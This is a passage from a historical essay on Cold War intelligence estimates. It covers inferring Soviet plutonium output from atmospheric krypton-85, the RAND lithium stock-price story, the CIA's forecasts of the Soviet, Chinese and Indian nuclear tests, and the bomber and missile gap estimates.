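Even with an accurate power figure, an analyst needs to know how efficient a plant's equipment is and what the plant is making to estimate its uranium output. The Soviet plant was producing about half as much as Oak Ridge if its equipment was as efficient as the American equipment, but only about a quarter if it needed twice as much electricity for the same work. Von Hippel, Albright and Levi (1986), in *Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals*, point out that since the mid-1970s the American plants had mostly made low-enriched fuel for power stations. An estimate that assumed all their electricity went into bomb uranium would have overstated the number of weapons being built.

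Even with public records, the conversion takes care. The American plants did enough enrichment work up to 1964 to make about 758 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium. The three physicists lowered this to 745 because for some years the plants had probably used leftover, partly depleted uranium as feed. They then subtracted about 11 tonnes for submarine fuel, along with the fuel for various other reactors. They could not produce a figure for Soviet enriched uranium.

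### Krypton-85 and Soviet plutonium

A plutonium reactor gives off far more energy as heat than it takes in as electricity. Albright, Levi and von Hippel (1985) published infrared images of hot water flowing from two plutonium reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. Such images can show that a reactor is running. The three physicists used a gas to estimate how much plutonium the Soviets had accumulated since the 1940s.

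Krypton-85 forms when uranium or plutonium atoms split. Like the xenon that American aircraft looked for over Germany, it escapes when workers dissolve used reactor fuel. But its half-life is almost 11 years, compared with five days for xenon, so it builds up in the air and spreads around the world, and scientists can measure it from a ship in the Atlantic.

The calculation in von Hippel and colleagues has four steps:

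1. They estimated the krypton in the whole atmosphere from samples that ships had taken on north–south voyages, and added back what had already decayed. By the end of 1983, all sources together had released about 145 million curies. (A curie is a unit of radioactivity.)
2. They subtracted what had come from nuclear explosions and from Western reactor fuel, about 86 million curies. This left about 59 million for the Soviet Union, which they rounded to 60 million, plus or minus 10 million.
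3. They worked out how much krypton accompanies each tonne of plutonium. A reactor that makes 0.86 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium leaves 0.373 million curies in its fuel after a year's cooling. Dividing one by the other gives 0.43 million curies per tonne.
4. They divided 60 million by 0.43 million, which gives about 140 tonnes of plutonium, plus or minus 25.

The estimate of 140 tonnes is an upper limit, because some of the Soviet krypton must have come from other fuel, such as that of submarines and power stations. When the physicists tested the method on the United States, it gave 110 tonnes, while their estimate from more direct American data was about 90. If the Soviets had used the same mixture of fuel, the Soviet estimate would fall to about 115 tonnes, but nobody outside knew the Soviet mixture.

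The 25 in "140 plus or minus 25" covers uncertainty in the krypton figures but leaves out the krypton from other fuel. Accounting for that krypton can only lower the answer, so the true figure is more likely to be below 140 than above it.

The limit also depends on all the krypton having escaped. The Soviet Union captured some and sold it abroad for about $300 a curie. The physicists assumed that the amount was negligible, as it was in the United States. If the Soviets had trapped a tenth of their krypton, the limit would have been about 155 tonnes. The physicists also subtracted Western releases, so errors in those figures affect the limit too. France reported about 50% more krypton from its plant at La Hague than the fuel it had processed there should have contained, and French officials did not answer requests for an explanation. But the discrepancy was less than a million curies, equivalent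 to about two tonnes of plutonium.

From mid-1972 to the end of 1983, Soviet krypton releases corresponded to producing 7.4 tonnes of plutonium a year, plus or minus 2.8, close to the American peak of the early 1960s. The United States had since cut production sharply, but the Soviet Union apparently had not.

After the Soviet Union broke up, von Hippel wrote in *Fissile Material Security in the Post-Cold-War World* that each superpower had produced between 100 and 200 tonnes of plutonium. The figure of 140 tonnes falls inside this range, but so would one 40% higher, so the agreement is a weak test. The range is also an American physicist's summary, not a Russian production record.

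### Lithium and the stock market

In the early 1950s, economists at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, wondered which metal went into the new hydrogen bomb. A colleague who knew, Herman Kahn, would not tell them. One of them, Armen Alchian, looked up the candidates (lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium) in a government yearbook, found out which companies made them, and asked a broker for their share prices. Shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had risen sharply. Alchian circulated a paper reporting this, but RAND made him withdraw it, and the paper is now lost.

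Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the study from newspaper price lists. He took the relevant test to be Castle Bravo on 1 March 1954, the first American test of a bomb fuelled by lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. The table shows how each share's price changed.

| Company (metal) | Two months before the test | March 1954 | All of 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
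| Lithium Corporation (lithium) | +73% | +28% | +461% |
| Beryllium Corporation (beryllium) | +10% | −5% | +64% |
| American Smelting (thallium) | +2% | +15% | +61% |
| Metal Hydrides (thorium) | −12% | +20% | +62% |
| Dow Jones average | +5% | +2% | +43% |

This inference resembles a material balance but is less exact. A bomb program that needs a scarce metal has to buy it from somebody, and a large new customer makes a small supplier more valuable. The government had decided in June 1951 to produce lithium for possible use in bombs. Employees and contractors could have known that orders were rising without knowing about bomb design, which may be why the share price rose so much before the test. The company's sales doubled in 1955 and again in 1956, so the investors were right about its prospects.

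The rise could have had other causes. About two-thirds of the lithium used in 1954 went into greases and ceramics, and higher demand for either would also have raised the share price, though Newhard found no commercial news big enough to explain the rise. *Popular Science* had suggested in 1952 that lithium might go into hydrogen bombs, so investors may partly have been acting on that speculation. But the magazine's suggestion cannot be the whole explanation, because the shares ended 1953 slightly lower than they started it.

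Alchian's own account also needs correcting. He remembered the price rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before a successful test in February. In Newhard's data, the shares cost $5.13 at the end of December 1953 and did not reach $13 until 23 March 1954, three weeks after the test. Either Alchian wrote the paper later than he remembered, or he had less striking evidence when he wrote it. If he made the inference after newspapers had reported a huge hydrogen explosion, it would be less impressive than a prediction.

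The method also needs a supplier that is small, specialised and publicly traded. Newhard left out Westinghouse, Monsanto and DuPont because they were so large that sales of one metal would hardly have affected their value. We probably also remember the story because the answer was right, since RAND would have had no reason to suppress a paper that named beryllium instead. Investors can also back a material before the designers have settled on it. The first American hydrogen bomb test, in November 1952, used liquid deuterium, so anyone who had read the *Popular Science* article, bought lithium shares and taken a rise in their price as confirmation would have been wrong about that bomb.

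## Predicting a first nuclear test: the Soviet Union, China and India

Governments usually want to know how much bomb material a rival can make so they can estimate when it will have a bomb. American intelligence analysts tried to predict the Soviet test of August 1949, the Chinese test of October 1964 and the Indian tests of May 1998, but all of them came sooner than the analysts expected. India had already exploded a device in 1974, so in its case they were watching for a return to testing.

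| | Soviet Union, 1949 | China, 1964 | India, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What analysts knew | The Soviets were making uranium metal; pre-war surveys showed little ore | A test site was nearly ready; they had found one small plutonium reactor | India could test at any time; its new government had promised nuclear weapons |
| What they inferred | The Soviets would be much slower than the Americans | China would have no bomb material before mid-1965 | The government would not accept the economic cost of a test |
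| What they told their government | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 at the earliest | Probably after the end of 1964 | No sign of a test in the near term |
| What happened | Test on 29 August 1949 | Test on 16 October 1964 | Tests from 11 May 1998 |

### Why the CIA expected the Soviet bomb in 1953

The officials who wrote the first American forecast, in October 1946, warned that any ten-year projection was "at best educated guesswork". Steury explains that they combined what they knew of Soviet industry and of the Soviet and German scientists with America's own experience of building a bomb. Soviet secrecy left them few facts about the program itself, so they based the forecast largely on the American experience.

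In June 1947 the analysts thought the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one Enrico Fermi's team had started in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test. In the analysts' worst case, the Soviets would work as fast as the Americans had and test a bomb in January 1950, 31 months after June 1947. The analysts called this date the "absolute lower limit".

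Igor Kurchatov's first reactor started on 25 December 1946, and the first Soviet test followed 32 months later, which almost exactly matches the American timeline. Steury's conclusion that American experience did not offer a valid timeline for the Soviet program therefore seems too harsh. The analysts counted from a date about five months too late, and then decided that the Soviets would be much slower than the Americans.

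One reason was uranium ore. The Americans controlled nearly all the known ore that was at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2%. An Anglo-American body, the Combined Development Trust, had taken control of uranium sources outside the United States. Western governments also restricted equipment exports, and by March 1948 the analysts believed that a shortage of laboratory equipment had left the Soviet atomic plants little room to expand. The CIA had also heard that Soviet leaders were worried about the program's slow progress in mid-1947.

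A shortage of uranium ore limits how many bombs a country can build much more than it delays the first one. In June 1947 the analysts credited the Soviets with 514 tons of uranium oxide, which contained about 435 tons of uranium. At 200 to 400 grams of plutonium per ton, the 6 kilograms for one bomb would come from 15 to 30 tons of uranium. A reactor needs more than that to run at all, but each American reactor at Hanford held roughly 200 tons, so the Soviet stock was enough for about two reactor loads. In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman that it had underestimated Soviet ore. It raised its estimate of Soviet production to at most 20 bombs by 1955 if the first came in 1953, or 50 if the first came in 1950, but it did not change either date for the first bomb.

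The analysts also thought the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project. They still thought so in July 1950, several months after the British arrested Klaus Fuchs.

### Other forecasts of the Soviet bomb

Most other official forecasts were also too late. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee expected a Soviet bomb by January 1951. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) reports that in April 1947 US Naval Intelligence gave 1952 as the earliest date, while Leslie Groves and Robert Oppenheimer thought the Soviets were a decade away. According to *Industrial Hubris*, in War on the Rocks, Groves predicted 20 years and Truman "never".

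Groves had consulted the companies that built the American plants. In May 1945 an official of DuPont, which had built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, told him that mechanics at a Moscow ammonia plant had let machinery "pound itself to death". On 1 June, several company heads gave their views to the committee considering post-war nuclear policy. James Rafferty of Union Carbide thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant. Walter Carpenter, the president of DuPont, thought they would need "at least four or five years" to build a plant like Hanford if they already had the basic plans.

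Carpenter's figure was more useful, because the first Soviet bomb used plutonium and the Soviets had stolen American designs. But in June 1948 Groves told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not build a bomb in less than a decade even with complete blueprints. As evidence, he cited the 12,000 construction drawings for the American diffusion plant. The Soviets did not need a diffusion plant for their first bomb.

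By July 1949 the analysts had found a different bottleneck. They had definite proof of a large Soviet program to make heavy water. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, explained that month's estimate in a note posted by the National Security Archive. He wrote that the Soviets could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951 if they were relying on heavy-water reactors alone. He had heard "not even low grade rumors" of reactor-grade graphite in the Soviet Union, though he did not rule out a graphite reactor. The analysts kept mid-1950 as the earliest date for a bomb because the Soviets appeared to have finished a chemical plant for extracting plutonium. Arneson suggested that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract, as the Americans had done during the war.

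According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the plutonium for the first Soviet bombs came from graphite reactors. The analysts had followed the heavy water because they could see it. The lack of rumours about graphite was weak evidence against its use, since they heard little about any Soviet atomic factory. The evidence of an extraction plant was a better guide, and it came eight weeks before the test. Arneson also noted that the analysts had assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly, because the military planners who used the estimates wanted to be on the safe side. Even so, the analysts predicted a later date than that of the actual test.

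### How air sampling found the test

Kodak had already detected one nuclear test by accident, through its fallout. In 1945 the company found that some of its film was fogged. Julian Webb, a Kodak physicist, traced the fogging to radioactive material in packing board from a mill in Indiana. He concluded that the material was fallout from the first American test, held that July in New Mexico, about a thousand miles from the mill, and that it had entered the board through the river water the mill used. The American bomb was public knowledge by then, so Kodak had not uncovered a secret program.

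The idea of monitoring for foreign nuclear tests came largely from Lewis Strauss, a former banker who joined the Atomic Energy Commission in April 1947. Within a week he was asking whether anyone was doing this. According to the National Security Archive, he wanted to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". In September General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, gave the job to the Army Air Forces. Scientists practised detection on American tests in the Pacific in 1948, and by the spring of 1949 an interim network was operating routinely. The CIA thought a Soviet test was probably four years away. If Strauss and his allies had planned around that date, the test might have gone undetected.

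On 3 September 1949, five days after the first Soviet test, an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters that caught dust from the air. Technicians found that the filters were radioactive. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111.

The CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), which went to Truman on 9 September, listed an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcanic eruption and gases blown from the Hanford plant as possible sources of the radioactivity. Scientists can tell these apart by chemistry. A volcano does not release fresh fission products, the radioactive atoms left when uranium or plutonium splits. A reactor produces them over weeks or months, while a bomb produces them all in an instant.

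The age of the debris reveals the difference. Barium-140 has a half-life of about 12.8 days and zirconium-95 one of about 64 days, so the ratio of barium to zirconium halves every 16 days:

1 ÷ (1/12.8 − 1/64) = 16.

A chemist who knows the ratio of two fission products at the moment of fission can therefore work out how long ago the fission happened. Other pairs give separate estimates of the age. All the pairs should give the same age if the debris came from a bomb, but different ages if it leaked from a reactor.

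The Air Force sent samples to Tracerlab, a private company, and to Los Alamos, and both found fission products. Los Alamos judged that these were probably no more than a month old. The Weather Bureau traced the air's path backwards and placed the explosion between 27 and 29 August. The Americans alerted the British, whose aircraft collected debris off Scotland, and the US Navy found debris in rainwater from Alaska and Washington. The debris showed that the bomb had contained plutonium.

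Truman announced the test on 23 September but did not explain how he knew. Soviet leaders had wanted to keep it secret so that the United States would have no reason to speed up its own program. Spies at the British Embassy later told them how the Americans had found out. The Americans had also recorded weak sound waves from the explosion at two stations, but noticed them only when they went back through the records. These signals helped them determine the time and place more precisely.

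The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee in October that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months". He was measuring from mid-1950, the earliest date the CIA had thought possible. The committee's chairman then read out the CIA's most probable date, mid-1953. A forecaster who gives both an earliest and a most probable date can later choose the more flattering one, so it helps to agree beforehand which one will be used to judge the forecast.

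Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, blamed the failure to predict the first Soviet test on estimates of Soviet ore that rested entirely on geological reasoning. Historians have suggested broader causes. Houghton blames the break-up of the wartime intelligence organisation, while two reviewers of his book, in a collection by Jackson and colleagues, think the government's mistake was to exclude scientists after the war. But the CIA's analysts of the Soviet program were physicists and engineers, so it seems more likely that they had the right training and too little influence or time. Their office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to atomic energy.

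### China: a test site without a known source of bomb material

By 1964 American cameras could photograph the places where China was preparing to test. China was also a much higher priority than the Soviet bomb had been for the CIA's analysts in the 1940s. The National Security Archive quotes Secretary of State Dean Rusk as saying in late 1963 that China accounted for 95% of American interest in a non-proliferation agreement.

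On 26 August 1964 the US intelligence agencies issued a Special National Intelligence Estimate, the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964). Photographs from earlier that month had convinced them that a suspect site at Lop Nur, in China's western desert, was for nuclear tests. The site had a 325-foot tower, and workers were building bunkers and instrument positions around it. The agencies thought it could be ready in about two months.

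They then asked whether China had the fissile material for a test there. The only Chinese plutonium reactor they had found was a small one at Baotou, which they thought had started in late 1963 at the earliest. They estimated that China would need at least 18 months from then to prepare a device, so it could not test before mid-1965. The uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou looked unfinished. They thought it possible but unlikely that China had a larger reactor they had not found, perhaps in the parts of Sichuan they had not photographed. They concluded that the test would probably come after the end of 1964.

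The agencies recognised that a nearly finished test site with no bomb was "incongruous". They reasoned that China might have started early because Lop Nur was remote and it wanted to avoid a last-minute delay, and that other parts of the Chinese weapons program had progressed unevenly. Both explanations were reasonable, but they led the agencies to give little weight to their best evidence.

On 29 September Rusk said publicly that China might explode a device "in the near future". He also promised that the United States would know about any test and would announce it. The next day NZPA-Reuter's *Chinese A-Blast Expected Soon* reported speculation that the test might take place on 1 October, the fifteenth anniversary of communist rule.

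On 15 October, the day before China's test, Chamberlain (1964) withdrew the written judgement of August. In *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, he told the CIA's deputy director that the site was essentially finished and that flights to the area had resumed. His staff had re-examined Baotou and found that the reactor's power supply was in place by March 1963, so the reactor might have started earlier than they had thought. He wrote that a test "could occur at any time", and in any case within six to eight months.

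The bomb contained enriched uranium, not plutonium, so the Baotou reactor's start date was irrelevant. The October memorandum had again ruled out Lanzhou as a source, although the plant had produced the uranium. Chamberlain's conclusion was right mainly because he gave more weight to the test site.

The forecast was a partial success. The agencies found the site and judged almost exactly when it would be ready, since the test came 51 days after they estimated "about two months". Their government also warned the public more than two weeks ahead. But the formal estimate was wrong on the question it was written to answer, because it predicted no test before January. On 26 August, the agencies' earliest date for a Chinese device, mid-1965, was about 309 days away, six times the actual wait. The 1948 forecast of the Soviet bomb was off by a smaller ratio, about 4.5 times, but by much more calendar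 time, nearly four years compared with about eight and a half months.

### The slowest input

A country can test once the last thing it needs is ready, so

test date = the latest of (site, bomb material, device, decision to test).

It may be able to get the bomb material in several ways, and only the quickest one matters:

material date = the earliest of (plutonium, enriched uranium, foreign supply).

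Overlooking a route to fissile material can only make a forecast later, as happened with the Soviet graphite reactors and the Chinese enrichment plant. A forecast is too early if the analyst forgets something the country needs. Analysts who know little about a program are likely to miss routes, so their estimates of when it will have the material tend to be late unless they allow for routes they have not found.

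A partial search that finds nothing is a reason to lower that allowance, but not to drop it. In 1964 the agencies had photographed about half of the places where the geography suited a reactor. If a hidden reactor had been equally likely to be at any of them, failing to find it would have halved the odds that it existed. The agencies had looked at the most likely places first, so the odds should have fallen by more than half, but not to zero.

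Analysts can also estimate when the slowest input will be ready without finding it. The Chinese knew when their uranium would be ready and had little reason to finish the test site long before then, so the state of the site was evidence of their own forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the reactor analysis alone gave a 20% chance of a test in 1964. Suppose also that a nearly finished site had an 80% chance of appearing by August if the test was due that year, and a 20% chance if it was due later. Seeing such a site by August would raise the chance of a 1964 test from 20% to 50%, because the likelihood ratio is 4. The agencies would then have had no grounds for saying that a test was more likely to come after the end of the year.

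### India: the tests nobody foresaw

By the 1990s India had the material, the know-how and a test site at Pokhran, in the desert southwest of Delhi. It lacked only a decision to test, which a prime minister could make in an afternoon without leaving any trace that a satellite could photograph.

In late 1995 American intelligence saw preparations for a test at Pokhran. The United States protested, and India did not test. India tested on 11 May 1998, two months after the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) came to power. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* confirms that American intelligence had no advance knowledge. George Tenet, the CIA's director, asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out why. Jeremiah presented his findings at a CIA news conference on 2 June 1998, but most of his recommendations remained secret.

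Jeremiah thought the main fault was the assumption that the BJP would "behave as we behave". The party had promised during the election to make India a nuclear power. American analysts and policymakers expected it to quietly drop the promise once in office, as Western parties often do. They also could not see why India would test and lose economic benefits. Jeremiah said the party was "dead serious". Its previous government had lasted only 13 days, and it now led a coalition of 14 parties, so it had reason to act quickly.

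Indian officials had also given public assurances that India would not test and that the government would set up a National Security Council. Jeremiah said there was some evidence that not all of India's leaders knew about the plan. An official who has not been told a secret can sincerely deny it, so a denial is weak evidence unless the listener knows that the official would have been told.

American intelligence paid little attention to India. Only one analyst was regularly assigned to watch for a test, because the agencies gave priority to "rogue states" and to places where American troops were deployed. They also collected more photographs and reports than their staff could review. The Christian Science Monitor's *A Wake-up for the CIA* reports that, according to Jeremiah, the agency had effectively no spies in India. The lack of spies mattered more than it would have in China in 1964,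 because a human source was probably the only way to learn of India's decision to test.

Jeremiah's team had ten analysts spend about five days reviewing everything the agencies had on the test area to see whether there had been signs of a test. They could piece together evidence that something might be happening. But crews had done many of the same things at Pokhran throughout the 1990s without a test following. If the same work goes on in most years, seeing it again does little to raise the probability of a test. To predict the test, an analyst would have had to notice what was unusual about the final days, which is much easier for people who already know that a test took place.

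Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside experts when a country goes through a major change, such as the BJP's election. He also suggested having analysts with a contrary view examine the same evidence. Some CIA analysts told him they had done that, but he observed that their answers were the same as over the previous decade. When asked how much of the surprise was an American failure and how much an Indian success, he said the two were "about equal."

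### What the protest in 1995 cost

The Americans' success in 1995 contributed to their failure in 1998. To persuade India not to test, they had to convince it that they knew about the preparations. The American ambassador revealed some of the evidence, and the press revealed more. Jeremiah said the Indians then avoided the signs they had learned the Americans were looking for. He thought the Americans "probably did suffer a little bit" as a result.

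He still considered the protest worthwhile because it had probably prevented a test in 1995 or 1996, which delayed the tests by more than two years. He also doubted that a warning in 1998 would have stopped the new government. If he was right, the Americans gave up a warning that would have been of limited use for a delay they valued. The agencies could not have known this in 1995, and in a future case a warning might stop a different government.

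Revealing a detection method does more harm when the other side can easily hide from it. India could hide its preparations by changing how its crews worked at the site. The Soviet Union learned how the Americans had detected its first bomb, but it could not keep fallout out of the air while it went on testing above ground. In 1964 Rusk could warn of a Chinese test with little risk, because the tower at Lop Nur already stood in the open and China was about to use it. A government that wants to protest against secret preparations can also reveal its conclusion and withhold the photographs, though the other side can more easily deny a claim made without evidence.

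## Counting weapons before they can be seen: the bomber gap, Sputnik and the missile gap

In the 1950s the American government wanted to know how many long-range bombers and missiles the Soviet Union would have several years ahead, so that it could decide how many of its own to buy. Its intelligence agencies had seen few of the bombers and no deployed missiles. They started from what they could observe, usually some test flights and the size of a factory, assumed a rate of production and projected it forward:

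future force = present force + production rate × time.

When the present force is close to zero, a forecast of its future size depends almost entirely on the assumed production rate. Suppose an analyst has seen 20 bombers and thinks the factory can make 15 a month. The forecast for four years ahead is 740 bombers. If the factory actually makes 3 a month, the figure will be 164. An analyst can estimate a factory's capacity from its floor space, but not how much of that capacity its owner will choose to use.

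### The bomber gap

In July 1955 the Soviet air force flew its new jet bomber, which NATO called the Bison, over Moscow at an air show. Western observers counted more Bisons than they had expected, probably because some aircraft flew past more than once. American analysts had a rough idea of the factory's size and assumed it could raise output as fast as a similar American plant. Intelligence agencies then forecast several hundred Soviet heavy bombers by the end of the decade, enough to overtake the American B-52 fleet. Newspapers called the predicted Soviet lead the bomber gap, and Congress voted more money for B-52s.

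In July 1956 the CIA began sending the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, over Soviet bomber bases. Its photographs showed far fewer heavy bombers than the forecasts implied, and the agencies cut their figures over the next few years. Their February 1960 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which the State Department later published as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, forecast 135 heavy bombers by the middle of that year.

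Any agency that disagreed with an NIE could print its own figures in a footnote. For mid-1960, the Army preferred 125 bombers and the Air Force accepted 135. For mid-1964, the Army forecast 75 and the Air Force 200, compared with 120 in the main text. The services nearly agreed about aircraft they could photograph, but their forecasts of aircraft the Soviets had not yet built differed widely.

Bombers are fairly easy to count because they need long runways and usually stand in the open. The CIA (1961) explained in an annex to a later NIE that it based its current bomber figures on good information about production and which units had which aircraft. Its missile figures depended much more on indirect evidence and on what analysts thought Soviet planners wanted.

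### What Sputnik showed

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The American public was astonished, but Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, an article in the CIA's own journal, write that the government had expected a Soviet satellite by the end of that year. Vince Houghton, a historian of American atomic intelligence, was somewhat sceptical. He told Code and Dagger, in *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017), that agencies sometimes release such documents to protect themselves. He also thought that Eisenhower's grasp of the bigger picture might have blinded him to the public reaction. The Soviets had announced that they planned to launch a satellite, so the forecast was not especially difficult.

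The agencies knew much less about Soviet missiles. In March 1957 they admitted in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* that positive intelligence was "minimal". That month they also reviewed their earlier missile estimates in the CIA's *Validity Study of NIE 11-6-54* (1957) and found that firm evidence was still "extremely meager" except in isolated cases.

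In December 1957 a Special NIE, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), set out what the agencies had learned from the Sputnik launches about Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The first satellite reportedly weighed 185 pounds, so its rocket needed about 100 metric tons of thrust in the first stage and 35 in the second. That rocket could also carry a 2,000-pound warhead 3,800 to 4,500 nautical miles. The second Sputnik, launched on 3 November, reportedly weighed 1,120 pounds, so its rocket needed either a third stage or a first stage about twice as powerful. A rocket with the more powerful first stage could carry the same warhead 5,000 to 6,000 nautical miles. The Soviets could clearly build a rocket powerful enough to reach the United States.

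The agencies learned less about accuracy. They wanted to know whether half of the Soviet missiles fired at a target would land within 5 nautical miles of it, but a satellite can stray from its planned orbit by much more than such a weapon could tolerate, and they did not know which orbits the Soviets had aimed for. A satellite launch also does not test whether a warhead can survive its return through the atmosphere, and the agencies could not tell from four launches how many missiles the Soviets were making. The intelligence chief of the Joint Staff thought that the first two launches, in August and September, had probably been rehearsals for the satellites, and that flight tests of a specific ICBM had not yet begun.

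The agencies had expected the first ten operational missiles in 1960 or 1961, but according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, they moved the date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The new date was too early. By 1961 most of them thought the missile had entered service around 1 January 1960, and the Army and Navy thought it had been even later.

The size of the rocket that launched Sputnik was a reason to doubt the bolder conclusion many people drew, that a country able to orbit a heavy satellite must have missiles ready to fire or would soon have them in large numbers. By June 1961 the agencies had established that the rocket weighed up to 500,000 pounds and had a thrust of about 750,000 pounds, or 340 metric tons. It was about twice the size of Atlas, the first American ICBM. It was a powerful space rocket but awkward to use as a weapon. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities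 for Long Range Attack* (1961) reported that it needed a railway spur, a large fixed site and a fuel that crews could not store in the missile.

### Where 500 missiles came from

In the Special NIE of December 1957, the agencies defined a first operational capability as ten prototype missiles and a "substantial" capability as 500. They called both definitions arbitrary. They then asked whether Soviet industry could supply 500 missiles and 50 launching sites.

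The agencies concluded that the Soviet Union could have 500 missiles ready two or at most three years after the first ten. It might have to build more than 700, because crews would use some for training and tests. The agencies assumed that factories would start at 6 or 7 missiles a month and reach 40 a month after 10 to 14 months. If output rose steadily over 12 months, the factories would make about 280 missiles in the first year and pass 700 some ten and a half months later, a little under two years from the start. The agencies estimated that the launching sites and their missiles would cost between $2.2 billion for lightly protected sites and $3.5 billion for heavily protected ones, and thought the Soviet economy could afford either.

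The calculation was about what the Soviets could do, and the agencies wrote that they had no evidence the Soviets were planning this program. But their first conclusion was that the Soviet Union would seek "a substantial ICBM capability as rapidly as possible", and a footnote on the same page defined "substantial" as 500 missiles. A reader who put the two together would have taken that number as a forecast.

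The agencies repeated the figures in August 1958, in the NIE that the State Department published as *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. They wrote that the Soviets could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. A footnote again explained, accurately, that the numbers measured capacity and "do not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles", but the dates and numbers were easier to remember than this caveat.

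### From capacity to needs to pace

By February 1960 the agencies were asking how many missiles the Soviets would want. They calculated that 400 to 500 on launchers in mid-1961 would give the Soviets a very high assurance of severely damaging the bases of American nuclear bombers. Having that many in time would have required a crash program. The agencies saw no sign of one, since test firings were proceeding at a deliberate pace, and they estimated that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961.

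The Air Force disagreed mainly about the Soviet goal, which it thought was "decisive military superiority". It forecast 185 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, within the main text's range, but 640 in mid-1963, above the main text's 350 to 450.

Six months later the agencies found that their calculations of Soviet needs varied too much with the assumptions to be reliable. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the resulting estimate, published by the State Department, describes three illustrative programs that would give the Soviets 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The director of the CIA thought 400 most likely, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The State Department and the Joint Staff expected a number between 400 and 700.

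By then the Soviets had been testing the missile for three years, and the agencies still could not positively identify any launching site outside the test range or any training of missile troops. The main text treated this as too little evidence to settle the matter. The Army objected that much of the evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient "leads to unrealistic over-estimation".

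In June 1961 the agencies relied mainly on their "sense of the tempo of the program" and on a judgement of how much they had probably missed. They estimated 50 to 100 launchers and assumed that the Soviets would add 50 to 100 a year, which gave a forecast of 100 to 200 in mid-1962, 150 to 300 in mid-1963 and 200 to 400 in mid-1964. They had reasonably good evidence for only two to four launch complexes, but estimated that 10 to 15 were in operation.

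The table shows how many launchers each agency expected or estimated for mid-1961. The first two rows instead give capacities, counted in missiles, and the last estimate is for September 1961. The figures in the August 1960 row come from a later memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Main text or CIA | State Department | Army and Navy | Air Force |
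|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | No separate figure | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| August 1958 | 500 in 1961 or 1962 | No separate figure | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Toward 200 | About 140 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | Between 150 and 200 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 75–125 | "A few" | At least 120 |
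| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | 10–25 | About 50 |
| Later finding | 4 | | | |

The last row comes from an NIE of October 1963, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). By then, the agencies had found that the Soviets had limited their first ICBM to four launchers at a single complex. The midpoint of the February 1960 estimate was about 42 times the true number, compared with 19 times for June 1961 and 4 times for September 1961. Because the true number is so small, counting just two pads at the test range as well would reduce each ratio by a third.

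### The estimate of September 1961

On 21 September 1961 the agencies replaced the June estimate with one that the State Department published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Censors removed the sources of the new evidence from the released text, but much of that evidence came from Corona, a series of American satellites that photographed the Soviet Union and dropped the film to Earth in capsules. U-2 flights over the Soviet Union had ended on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down. Corona returned its first film that August, less than three weeks after the agencies approved the estimate with the three programs.

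The first Corona film left the question open. Ten months later, in June 1961, the agencies still estimated 50 to 100 launchers. They had only partial coverage of the areas best suited to the missile, and said they could not tell whether they had found so few sites because of gaps in coverage and Soviet secrecy or because the Soviets had built so few.

By September, analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to contain missiles. They had positively identified three missile complexes, all under construction, and found a possible fourth. They had found many other suspected areas empty. Only Plesetsk, in the north, was likely to have operational missiles, and they could not confirm that it had any.

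A rough calculation shows how much this should have changed the June estimate. If 12 complexes were operating and each had an independent 50% chance of appearing in the photographs, the chance of seeing no more than one would be about 0.3%. Clouds or wrong assumptions about where complexes were likely to be could have hidden several at once, but 12 operating complexes had still become very unlikely.

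Evidence from the test range helped analysts interpret the photographs. The launching pads at the new complexes resembled a type at the range that was too simple for the big first ICBM and seemed to suit a smaller one. The Soviets were testing new, smaller missiles that year. Of 39 launch operations between January and 17 September, 26 involved new vehicles, and only about half of those were generally successful. The agencies concluded that the new missile would not be ready until the second half of 1962, so the complexes could not yet add to the Soviet force. They inferred that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of the first ICBMs and wait for a better one.

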